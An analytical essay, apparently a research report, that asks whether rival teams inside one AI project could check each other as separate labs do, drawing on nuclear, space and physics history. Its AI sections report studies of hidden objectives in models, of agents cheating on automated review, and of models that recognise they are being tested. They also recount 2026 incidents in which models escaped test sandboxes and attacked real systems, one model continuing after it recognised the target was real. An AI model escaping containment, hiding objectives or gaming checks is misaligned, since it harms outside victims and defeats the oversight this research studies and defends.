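Lack of money and time also kept Soviet engineers from building a test stand for the N1's complete first stage, so they never fired it on the ground. NASA fired the Saturn V's first stage on the ground before flying it. Skipping this test was especially dangerous for the N1 because its first stage had so many engines. If each engine works on 99% of flights, all five of the Saturn V's first-stage engines work on 95% of flights, but all 30 of the N1's work on only 74%. The N1 could fly with a few engines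 shut down, but its designers had to discover in flight how the engines affected one another.

The quarrel with Glushko contributed to the failures because it left Korolev with many small engines from an inexperienced supplier. A united Soviet program with the same budget and starting date would probably still have finished behind Apollo, but it might have had a working rocket by the early 1970s.

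Rivalry caused less trouble when someone had the authority to end an argument. General Groves could move people and money between the Manhattan Project's competing approaches. NASA's centres disagreed strongly about how to reach the Moon, until the agency chose in 1962 to send a small lander down from a spacecraft in lunar orbit. Wernher von Braun, who ran the rocket centre and had preferred another plan, accepted the decision and built the rocket it required.

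### Why sponsors close second teams

A second team is hard to defend while the first is doing well. If the first team has a 5% chance of a serious failure each year, it has about a 60% chance of going ten years without one. In that case, the sponsor will have spent ten years paying for a backup it never needed, while other programs went without the money.

In February 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, a former chairman of Motorola, proposed a much smaller role for Livermore in nuclear weapons. The Cold War was over, and the government was not ordering new warheads. The task force wanted Livermore to transfer its direct support of the stockpile to the other weapons laboratories over about five years. Livermore would keep enough expertise to review their work while the government looked for other ways to get it reviewed.

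The proposal was reasonable if the country mainly needed Livermore to design weapons, but with nuclear testing over, the country was about to depend much more on a second laboratory's checks. In September 1995, President Clinton decided to keep all three laboratories as part of his plan to maintain the weapons without tests. Livermore was also a large employer in California, so its survival does not prove that politicians valued its second opinion.

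The Pentagon ended the contract for an alternative F-35 fighter engine in April 2011, after the government had spent about $3 billion on it. Pratt & Whitney made the main engine, and General Electric and Rolls-Royce were developing the alternative to fit the same aircraft. Supporters expected competition to lower engine prices, and they worried about relying on a single type of engine for most of the country's future fighters. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, argued that finishing the second engine would cost another $2.9 billion and that the promised savings were uncertain. The Pentagon had repeatedly tried to cancel it, but Congress kept restoring the money.

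In June 2014 a Pratt & Whitney engine caught fire as an F-35 prepared to take off in Florida, and the Pentagon grounded the whole fleet. Aircraft with the other engine might have kept flying. But the F-35s flew again within weeks and Pratt & Whitney fixed the fault, so one fire does not show that the second engine would have been worth another $2.9 billion. A much longer grounding, or one during a war, would have made Gates's decision look far worse, and he could not know whether either would happen when he made it.

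### NASA's two crew capsules

NASA kept a second team when it replaced the Space Shuttle. In 2014 it awarded Boeing a $4.2 billion fixed-price contract and SpaceX a $2.6 billion one to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) explains that the agency wanted two different spacecraft so it would still have one if the other was late or grounded.

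SpaceX, the company with less experience, succeeded first. Its Crew Dragon carried its first astronauts in 2020, while Boeing's Starliner had trouble on its early uncrewed flights. Starliner launched with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024. On the way to the station it leaked helium and five of its thrusters failed, and Wilmore had to take manual control for a time. The capsule docked, but NASA decided that bringing the astronauts home in it was too risky, so it returned empty that September. Wilmore and Williams came back in a Dragon in March 2025, after 286 days in space on a mission NASA had planned to last a week or two.

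Hiring two companies worked as insurance for NASA. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* (2026) finds that the agency had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long record in spaceflight. If NASA had hired only one company in 2014, it could easily have chosen Boeing, and would have depended on Russia to carry its astronauts for years longer. The fixed price also limited what this insurance cost the government, while Boeing had lost more than $2 billion on Starliner by 2025.

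SpaceX did not detect any of Starliner's faults, because it was building a different spacecraft and was not responsible for reviewing Boeing's. NASA could not learn from a successful Dragon flight that Starliner's thrusters would fail. It found out when they failed in space, and then investigated them with flight data and ground tests.

NASA's desire for a second provider also affected how it judged Starliner's safety. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* lists this as one of three root causes an independent investigation found. The others were Boeing's propulsion design, which let hardware operate outside its tested limits, and NASA's hands-off management. According to Aerospace America, the desire for two providers sometimes overrode technical concerns. Scientific American reports that staff outside Boeing and the crew program felt particularly excluded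 during the mission and worried about access to data.

Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, presented these findings in February 2026 and said "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds." The investigators had finished their report in November 2025, a month before he took office. He had flown twice on SpaceX's Crew Dragon as a private astronaut, so the timing matters to anyone who might suspect him of favouring the company.

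In September 2026 Isaacman announced plans for more Starliner flights. WUSF's *NASA and Boeing committed to Starliner astronaut missions after capsule fixes* (2026) quotes him as saying that NASA "continues to see real value in having two crew transportation providers." NASA expects to spend about $359 million on fixing the capsule and certifying a new rocket to replace the one its manufacturer is retiring. Texas Public Radio's *NASA and Boeing are moving forward with a Starliner launch* (2026) reports that the agency cut Boeing's contract from six flights to four in 2025 but may now restore the other two.

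Emily B (2026) reports in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* that by late October 2026 NASA had scheduled an uncrewed Starliner cargo flight for January 2027. Starliner would not carry astronauts again until 2028, and NASA plans to stop using the space station in 2030, so a second capsule could be useful there for only a short time. There is still some case for one, because SpaceX plans to replace Dragon with its much larger Starship, and a serious fault in Dragon before 2028 would leave NASA with no American alternative.

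### What does a useful rival need?

The sponsor must protect the second team's funding long enough to find out whether the team is any good. Livermore, for example, needed about three years to produce a successful design. But the sponsor can protect a team without accepting its product. NASA could have kept paying Boeing while refusing to put astronauts in Starliner. Managers who are responsible both for keeping a second provider and for deciding whether its spacecraft is safe may relax the safety standard to save the provider.

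A rival also needs its own staff and methods. CDF could expose the error in DØ's Omega-b measurement because it had a separate detector and analysis. Separate staff are not enough, since Knight and Leveson's students worked apart and still made many of the same mistakes.

The two teams should be about equally competent. The National Academies list this among the key features of the Cold War weapons program. According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary, Apostolakis replied to Sagan that an extra guard is not truly redundant unless that guard can perform the whole function. A sponsor that gives its second team the weaker staff, or only part of the job, may be paying for a backup that could not take over.

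These conditions are nearly enough when the second team serves as insurance. SpaceX could bring the astronauts home without ever having seen Boeing's test data. A sponsor who wants one team to find the other's mistakes has to provide more.

The checking team must be able to see the original evidence or produce its own. Los Alamos produced its own by testing an X-ray laser. NASA had a limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulators but did not use that right. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, NASA therefore never fully analysed the failures in the simulations. NASA was Boeing's customer rather than its rival, but a rival without the data would have had the same difficulty.

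Critics must also be able to reach the sponsor without the first team's permission. Roy Woodruff's letters about the X-ray laser went unsent because he had to go through the director of the laboratory he was criticising. Reporting to the director, as Sandia's internal assessors do, protects critics from the designers but not from a director who wants good news.

Internal rivalry fails unless someone with authority over both teams responds to what the critics report. When Los Alamos told Livermore of its doubts about the X-ray laser, nobody outside Livermore had to respond, and Teller kept making larger claims. Whoever responds also needs the power to enforce a decision. In the Soviet lunar program, an expert commission endorsed Korolev's rocket but could not make Glushko build its engines.

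The arbiter should have no stake in either team's survival. In a bitter rivalry, almost every expert critic has something to gain, as Chelomei did when he attacked the N1, so the arbiter has to judge the critics' evidence rather than their motives. The arbiter should also have a deadline. NASA took 21 months to classify Starliner's 2024 flight as a serious mishap, and its inspector general found that the resulting delays were still affecting the program in 2026.

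## How could a single AI project contain real rivals?

A modern AI model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, that a developer adjusts through training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. This stage usually takes much of the computing power, or compute. In post-training, the developer makes the model useful and tries to align it, which means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend. The developer then tests the model and decides whether to release it. A centralised AI project could duplicate any of these stages, but some would cost far more to duplicate than others.

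### What the proposals leave open

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively argue against merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. Their main concern is that a merger would concentrate power. They say little about how a merged project should organise its staff, but they point out that teams inside it might still race one another. A merger would also remove the reason competing companies have to scrutinise each other's systems.

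A project director could try to restore that scrutiny by setting up rival teams. But Hadshar and Davidson warn that checks inside a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to abandon. Unlike a company, which cannot get rid of inconvenient competitors, a director can close a second team, as the Pentagon did when it cancelled the second F-35 engine.

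Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a coalition of democratic countries modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project. The project would hire "one or more companies" to develop AGI, and the choice would need a two-thirds majority. The design therefore permits rival contractors but does not require them, and the paper does not explain how they would check each other. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as work in progress that Forethought does not plan to continue, so the lack of detail is not surprising.

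Forethought's 2024 note also sketches a hybrid, in which one central body pre-trains the models and tests their safety, while several private companies fine-tune them and compete to sell the results. A fuller version raised in discussion of the note has more than five such companies, each checking the safety of its own products. The companies might well catch one another's mistakes in fine-tuning. But they would all build on the same pre-trained model, so a flaw in it could affect every product. The central body would also test its own work, and the companies best placed to criticise it would depend on it for their models.

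### Four designs and their rough cost

The table estimates the compute and staff that four designs would need in an imaginary project. For each new model, the project uses 100 units of compute: 85 for pre-training, 10 for alignment and 5 for safety tests. It employs 1,000 technical staff, of whom 600 build the model, 300 align it and 100 test it. These figures are invented, but the large differences between the designs are probably realistic.

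| Design | Historical model | What the project duplicates | What probably stays shared | Extra compute | Extra staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second alignment method | Manhattan Project's parallel routes | Alignment training | Pre-trained model, safety tests | 10 | 300 |
| A second model line | Los Alamos and Livermore | Data preparation, training and testing | Chips, public text, published research | 100 | 1,000 |
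| Repeating safety findings from scratch | ATLAS and CMS | Tests, scoring and analysis | The model under test | 5 | 100 |
| Formal review before training or release | Reviews between weapons laboratories | Senior experts, and compute to rerun key experiments | The first team's data and records | 1 | 50 |

### Several ways to align one model

In the cheapest version of parallel routes, several teams would each align a copy of the same pre-trained model by a different method. The project would pay for pre-training only once, then choose the best result or combine methods that had each partly worked. However, all the teams would inherit any fault from pre-training. If they also used the same safety tests, they might all produce models that passed without being safe.

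AI systems can now do some of this work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five AI agents to correct ten known failures in small AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, an AI company with which two of the three researchers are affiliated. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score based on several safety tests, and tried again. The agents had up to 48 hours and could read one another's results.

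Twenty-eight human researchers submitted 30 ideas for correcting seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chip it used for training, while a human researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher costs for an eight-hour day.

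Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. Researchers at the leading AI companies might also have produced stronger ideas. The study does show that a project could make many more attempts at alignment than it could with human staff alone.

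More attempts did not produce more variety, though. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used the same general technique. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the published research the agents read. If a project asked two teams of identical agents for a method, both would usually propose the same one.

This did not seem to hurt the agents' scores. Teams that explored more widely did no better, and starting five agents from five different human ideas did not help either. In a test on sycophancy, agents achieved 23% of the possible gain when they could read each other's results and 17% when they could not, though each figure comes from a single run. When a reliable score is available, agents may do better by copying whatever works than by staying independent. But a sponsor who wants a second team to catch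 mistakes in the scoring itself needs one that does not simply copy the first.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much larger model. In about 60 hours, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The agent had used the same audit to choose its methods, so the 65% may be too high. Even so, the result suggests that a second attempt at alignment could cost far less than the 300 extra staff in the table.

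### Two separate model lines

A second model line would be the closest equivalent of Livermore. Two teams would collect and filter their own data, write their own training code, and produce different models. If a hidden fault in one team's data damaged its model, the other model would probably be unaffected, and the project could use it instead. The teams could also use each model to check the other's work.

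This last benefit will matter more as AI does more of the research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI agents' mistakes may be more correlated than those of human researchers, because the agents can share weights, training data and training methods. If they are right, two groups of human researchers who both rely on one model would be less independent than they look on an organisation chart. If the project had two model lines, each group could use a different one.

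The lines would still have a lot in common. Both would learn from much of the same public text, and their designers would have read the same research papers. The project would probably buy the same chips for both. Either team might also use the other's model to generate training data. This would save effort but could pass on that model's faults, so the project would need a rule against it.

Cost is the main obstacle. Forethought's 2026 design projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so duplicating it would cost another $1 trillion. A second run with a tenth of the compute would still cost about $100 billion, and the weaker model it produced might not be able to check the stronger one.

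But under the same design, the project would spend enough to make its training runs three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. A project that could afford a run ten times larger could instead train two models, each with a run five times larger. This split would reduce the project's lead over outside competitors, which Forethought wants to be large so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments. With a smaller lead, the project would have less time to do so.

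Two lines would also give spies two sets of weights to steal, while one possible advantage of a merger is having fewer models to protect. This design is the most likely of the four to recreate the race between companies, because each team would want the project to release its model. The director could reduce that pressure by giving both teams the same release date and rewarding them for finding faults in each other's models.

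### Repeating a safety finding from scratch

A second team could also test the first team's finished model instead of building its own, much as the ATLAS and CMS experiments share one collider. The second team would write its own test scenarios, choose how to score the answers, and reach a conclusion before seeing the first team's. This would take much less compute than developing a second line of models.

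Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI tried something like this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The main tool was an AI agent that acted out difficult situations with each model, in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A second AI model scored the results.

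Bowman and colleagues found no model severely misaligned. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the researchers expected to help simulated users with harmful requests, and every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models were good at following the right instructions when a user tried to override them. On tests of factual accuracy, those models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided some false statements but made them less useful.

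The exercise broadened the testing more than it revealed unexpected problems. OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, but that some of the tests covered situations outside its usual range, such as whether a model would report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. Both companies had already released the models, so even a serious finding would have come too late to prevent their release.

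Both companies also made errors because they were testing unfamiliar systems. On one of OpenAI's tests of resistance to manipulation, Anthropic's models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which had marked some careful, safe replies as failures. Anthropic had built its test software for its own models, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using the simulated tools in about 6% of conversations. A second team can therefore raise false alarms because it does not know the system well.

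When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it could not use tests that required access to a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because Anthropic's software did not support that model. In a single project, a director could avoid some of these problems by ordering the first team to give the second full access and technical help. But if the second team also borrowed the first team's test software and grader, it might repeat the first team's mistakes. Bowman and colleagues expect such close coordination between companies to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organising, although OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run.

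### Looking for a planted fault

The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise could not show how many faults both companies missed, because nobody knew how many there were. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault themselves. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams examine a model with a hidden objective without telling them what it was, and three teams found it.

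A sponsor who picked one of those teams at random would have had a one in four chance of choosing the team that missed the objective. Any two teams would have included at least one that found it. This is encouraging for the case for using a second team, but the exercise had only one planted objective, so it cannot show whether good teams tend to miss the same faults.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, provide more data, though from AI investigators rather than human teams. They planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When it also had summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it succeeded in only 30.9% but was better at finding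 different behaviours.

The contrast was especially clear for two behaviours. The standard agent found one related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and one that involved deferring to users in only 17 of 64. With Petri's summaries, the agent found them in 37 and 41 runs. Across both behaviours, the two versions did almost equally well, with 77 and 78 successes in 128 runs each. The table uses these rates to estimate how often a pair of agents would both miss a behaviour, assuming that separate runs on the same behaviour fail independently.

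| Pair of agents | Both miss the animal welfare behaviour | Both miss the deferring behaviour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard agents | 0.4% | 53.9% | 27.2% |
| Two agents with Petri | 17.8% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| One of each | 2.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

Replacing one of two standard agents with an agent that has Petri would nearly halve the number of cases both miss. However, the mixed pair is only slightly better than two agents with Petri. Sheshadri and colleagues also chose these behaviours to illustrate how the versions differed, so a typical pair of methods would probably complement each other less well. Still, a project that can afford a second testing team should give it different tools from the first.

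### Review before training or release

Before a large training run, a second team would formally review the data, the model's intended goals, and the results that would make the developers stop the run. Before release, it would review the case that the model was safe. The reviewers would need to be able to train such a model themselves, as Livermore's designers could build a warhead like the ones they reviewed. The 50 reviewers in the cost table are therefore a realistic estimate only if the project can borrow them from a second model line, because without that work their skills would gradually go out of date.

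Chen and colleagues built a small automated version of the first kind of review. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training began and could not change the paper after seeing the results. An AI monitor compared the paper with the agent's code and rejected any method that broke the rules or differed from its description. After the runs, another check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

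The reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had done the research, so reviewer and researcher may have shared blind spots. The 39 cases are only those the checks caught. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate its results.

Reviewers who read only finished reports may also miss mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that because developers train AI models to win human approval, the mistakes left in the models' research will tend to be those that people are least likely to notice. AI agents can also produce research much faster than people can read it. Reviewers would therefore need the original data, enough compute to repeat some experiments, and the right to choose which ones.

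Review uses little compute, but it takes time. If the project trained two models a year and held a month-long review before training each one and another before releasing it, the reviews would take up to four months of every year. The project could save some of this time by starting reviews while other work continued.

### Disagreements that no test can settle

Alignment often has no decisive test, a problem for all four designs that the bomb designers did not have before 1992. A developer can observe how a model behaves in simulated situations, but the important question is how it will behave when it has the power to do serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely give it that power to find out. Researchers must instead rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or measurements of what happens inside the model, and judge how much that evidence reveals.

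Suppose one team concludes that a new model is safe because it behaved well in 10,000 tests. The other team replies that the model could tell it was being tested. Another 10,000 tests of the same kind would not change either team's mind. Competent experts can disagree about such questions for years, but the project has to decide sooner than that whether to release the model.

A small disagreement of this kind arose within Anthropic's half of the 2025 exercise. In the main set of conversations, o3 resisted misuse about as well as Anthropic's best model, or better. Bowman and colleagues then had a different AI agent investigate each model 50 times, choosing its own lines of questioning. In those investigations, o3 did no better than the Claude models. The two methods measured somewhat different things, so both results could be right, but it was unclear which better predicted how o3 would behave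 with real users.

Agreement can mislead a project too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that all support a model's safety but rest on one shared assumption. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Each paper is certain to give a favourable result if the model is safe, and has a 50% chance of giving one by mistake if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results reduce the chance of danger to about 0.02%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that all ten papers would then be favourable whether or not the model is safe. The chance of danger is then about 2.5%, roughly 100 times higher.

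Splitting the same amount of research between two teams could reduce this risk. If each team wrote five papers, and the teams relied on different assumptions that each had a separate 10% chance of being false, ten favourable results would leave about a 0.4% chance of danger. Two teams that relied on the same assumption would be no better than a single team.

When the teams disagree, the project can try to divide the dispute into smaller questions with clear answers. For example, the teams might agree on an experiment to find out if the model recognises when it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues think this can help if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original one. But some of the smaller questions will still depend on judgement, and nobody has a good method for combining the answers when their uncertainties are related.

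The project could also test both teams on models with planted faults. A team that finds most of the faults deserves more weight in a dispute, but a good record on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, the most successful tool found the hidden behaviour in 58% of runs overall and in more than 80% of runs on models trained in one way, but it gave little or no advantage on the hardest models.

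Some disputes will remain, so the project needs a rule for handling them in advance. In Forethought's 2026 design, releasing a model requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States could not approve a release alone. But the governments casting those votes would have to choose between two groups of experts. They would have no test to guide them and would be strongly tempted to believe the group that promised an earlier release. The treaty could instead require the project to hold a model back while either team objected, and give the objecting team a fixed period to produce evidence that the other team could examine. After that, someone would still have to decide how much doubt was acceptable.

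## Would internal rivals catch what separate AI labs catch?

The case that rival teams inside a single AI project would catch as many errors as separate companies do rests on three premises:

1. Separate AI companies, or labs, catch each other's errors.
2. They do so because of particular features, such as having their own leaders and being free to publish.
3. A single project could reproduce those features.

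Events in 2026 suggest that separate labs help expose each other's errors, but mostly by publishing their own, and that this would be hard to copy within a single project.

### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

Labs can catch each other's errors only if they don't all make the same ones. The judgement of two labs' staff is hard to compare, but researchers can compare the labs' models on questions with known answers.

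*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It used data from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, the models matched 60% of the time. Random choices would match a third of the time, because every question there has three wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, which had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

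These figures partly reflect wrong answers that would tempt people too. They also don't measure how often two models fail on the same question, so they can't be used in the earlier formula for joint misses.

The study is more useful for showing what makes two models alike. After adjusting for accuracy, it found that two models from the same company matched only about two percentage points more often on Helm than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered more; a model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched others about five points more often. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added nearly seven points. A rival's model is therefore a slightly more independent check than another model from the same lab. This helps the case for a merger, because a project with two model lines might lose little of the variety that separate companies now provide.

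Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. On Helm, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity between models after removing the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Two models with the same accuracy that do so on 91% of questions score 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account.

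Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, so the cause is probably not just that some questions are hard for every model, which is how Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures would explain it. The study did not establish the cause.

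Shared mistakes matter most when one model grades another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others, and the judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models weaker than itself because it accepts any wrong answer it would also have given. If a lab has a competitor's model check its own model's work, the competitor's model could therefore approve an error that both models make.

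*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts instead of multiple-choice answers, using 568 questions put to GPT-4o and to models from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts with unbiased, equally large errors reduces the mean squared error by 53% at a correlation of 0.2, but by only 15% at 0.77.

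That comparison probably exaggerates how much the models share. An error here is the gap between a forecast and what happened, and all the forecasters face the same events. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. The human figures also come from different questions.

None of these studies measured whether models share dangerous faults, such as deceiving their users, and most of the models studied are now old. They also offer little evidence about the labs' staff, whose assessments of a model may differ even when their own models' assessments would not. But they are a reason not to count each company as a fully independent check, especially as labs delegate more of their research to AI.

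### Who found the accidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, several organisations discovered that AI models had reached computer systems outside the test environment during security tests. In these tests, developers ask a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and the model is supposed to attack only that network.

| Whose models | Who ran the test | What they reached | How it came to light |
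|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
| Anthropic | Irregular, a contractor | Three organisations | Anthropic searched its old test records |
| OpenAI | Irregular | A real website | Irregular told OpenAI |
| Meta | Irregular | An outside organisation | Meta disclosed it, and Irregular linked it to the fault Anthropic had reported |
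| OpenAI and another lab | UK AI Security Institute | Outside internet services | The institute's monitoring noticed unusual data transfers |

The Hugging Face attack took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that models in an internal test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face gave the first public warning, before any competing lab, when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

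Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to begin searching its own tests for similar behaviour two days later. Anthropic checked 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. Irregular's test environment should have had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

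Anthropic told Irregular about its cases on 27 July. OpenAI (2026) reports that two days later Irregular told it about a similar case involving OpenAI's models. In that case, and in the most serious of Anthropic's, the simulation's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models also broke into outside systems during Irregular's tests. An Irregular spokesperson attributed Meta's case to the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

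This was a common-cause failure across three competing companies. Each had its own managers and safety staff, but all three relied on the same contractor to keep the tests sealed, so there was largely one safeguard, not the three that the number of companies would suggest.

The other two cases had different causes. OpenAI's models broke out of the company's own test through a previously unknown software flaw. The UK AI Security Institute had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them clearly how they could use it. The institute identified 19 events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another lab's models. It contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

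None of the labs found a fault by inspecting a competitor's systems. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own failures, and Anthropic's discovery probably led Irregular to find OpenAI's, so the contractor that had spread the fault also passed on the warning. The first premise is therefore partly right, but the teams at CDF and DØ, the Tevatron's two detectors, tested each other's claims directly, and these labs did not. A project that kept its accidents secret could lose the benefit of separate labs even if it kept all its formal reviews.

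### What do separate companies add?

A lab with its own leaders can act on a warning without anyone else's permission. Anthropic stopped all its security tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records, though nobody had accused it of anything.

The freedom to publish mattered even more. Anthropic would have had no reason to begin its search that week if OpenAI had kept quiet. Competition may encourage this openness. Forethought's 2024 note suggests that labs may publish safety work to look more responsible than their competitors. Anthropic's account of its accidents reads partly like an attempt to do that. It lists how they differed from OpenAI's, including that Anthropic found its own and that its newest model stopped once it realised the target was real. But Anthropic also disclosed that in all four runs of one test, an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that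 it was attacking a real system and had continued.

Separate companies also give people who disagree with their employer somewhere else to work. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which was trying to keep future AI systems under human control. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and joined Anthropic's safety research team. According to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*, he said publicly that OpenAI had not given his team the computing power it had promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later repeated the company's pledge to spend 20% of its computing power on safety. The pledge does not prove that Leike's criticism changed anything, but he was able to criticize OpenAI publicly and continue the same work elsewhere.

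Even so, OpenAI had considerable power over people who left. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that, until May 2024, the company's contracts let it take back stock options and required employees to remain silent. A critic who can move to another employer can still face a financial risk for speaking out.

The Superalignment team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, made a different research bet by founding Safe Superintelligence, a company that concentrates on safety, and did not have to persuade OpenAI to fund it. A new company like this gives society some insurance in case the established labs' methods fail, but it helps catch their errors only if it publishes what it learns or tests their models. Different technical bets may also produce less variety than their backers expect. Goel and colleagues found signs that giving a language model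 a different basic design might do little to make its mistakes differ from those of other models.

All four features are real, but some are better at catching errors than others. In 2026, most of the benefit came from publication and leaders who could respond to it.

### What could one authority copy?

A single sponsor could reproduce much of the checking that separate labs provide by giving two teams separate heads and fixed budgets, funding rival methods, and letting critics move between the teams. Los Alamos and Livermore have long worked roughly this way. The table shows what a sponsor could copy and what would be lost if the same authority controlled budgets, secrecy and careers.

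| Feature of separate labs | What a single project could copy | What would end |
|---|---|---|
| Own leaders | Two team heads, each able to stop its own work | The power to resist the project's director |
| Freedom to publish | Reports shared between the teams and with a government board | Publication against the sponsor's wishes |
| Jobs for dissenters | Transfers to the other team | An employer outside the sponsor's control |
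| Different research bets | Guaranteed money for rival methods | Bets that the sponsor considers worthless |

Thermal diffusion survived the Manhattan Project's rejection only because the Navy was paying for it. A merged AI project could set money aside for unpopular ideas, but it would still decide which of them to fund.

Secrecy is the larger problem. Suppose four labs discover the same fault, and each has a 30% chance of publishing it. If they decide independently, there is a 76% chance that at least one will publish (1 − 0.7⁴). If one authority decides for all four, the chance is 30%. The labs' decisions are not fully independent, so 76% is too high, but one publication is enough to warn everyone. In a merged project, the second team could learn of the fault from an internal report, but people outside the project would learn of it only if the authority agreed to tell them.

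The project would also control researchers' careers, which would reinforce this secrecy. Leike could leave OpenAI and work on the same problems at Anthropic. If the government banned advanced AI development outside the project, a researcher who fell out with the project's director would have to leave the field or work somewhere much less advanced. Transferring to the rival team would help someone who had quarrelled with a manager, but not someone who thought the whole project was behaving dangerously.

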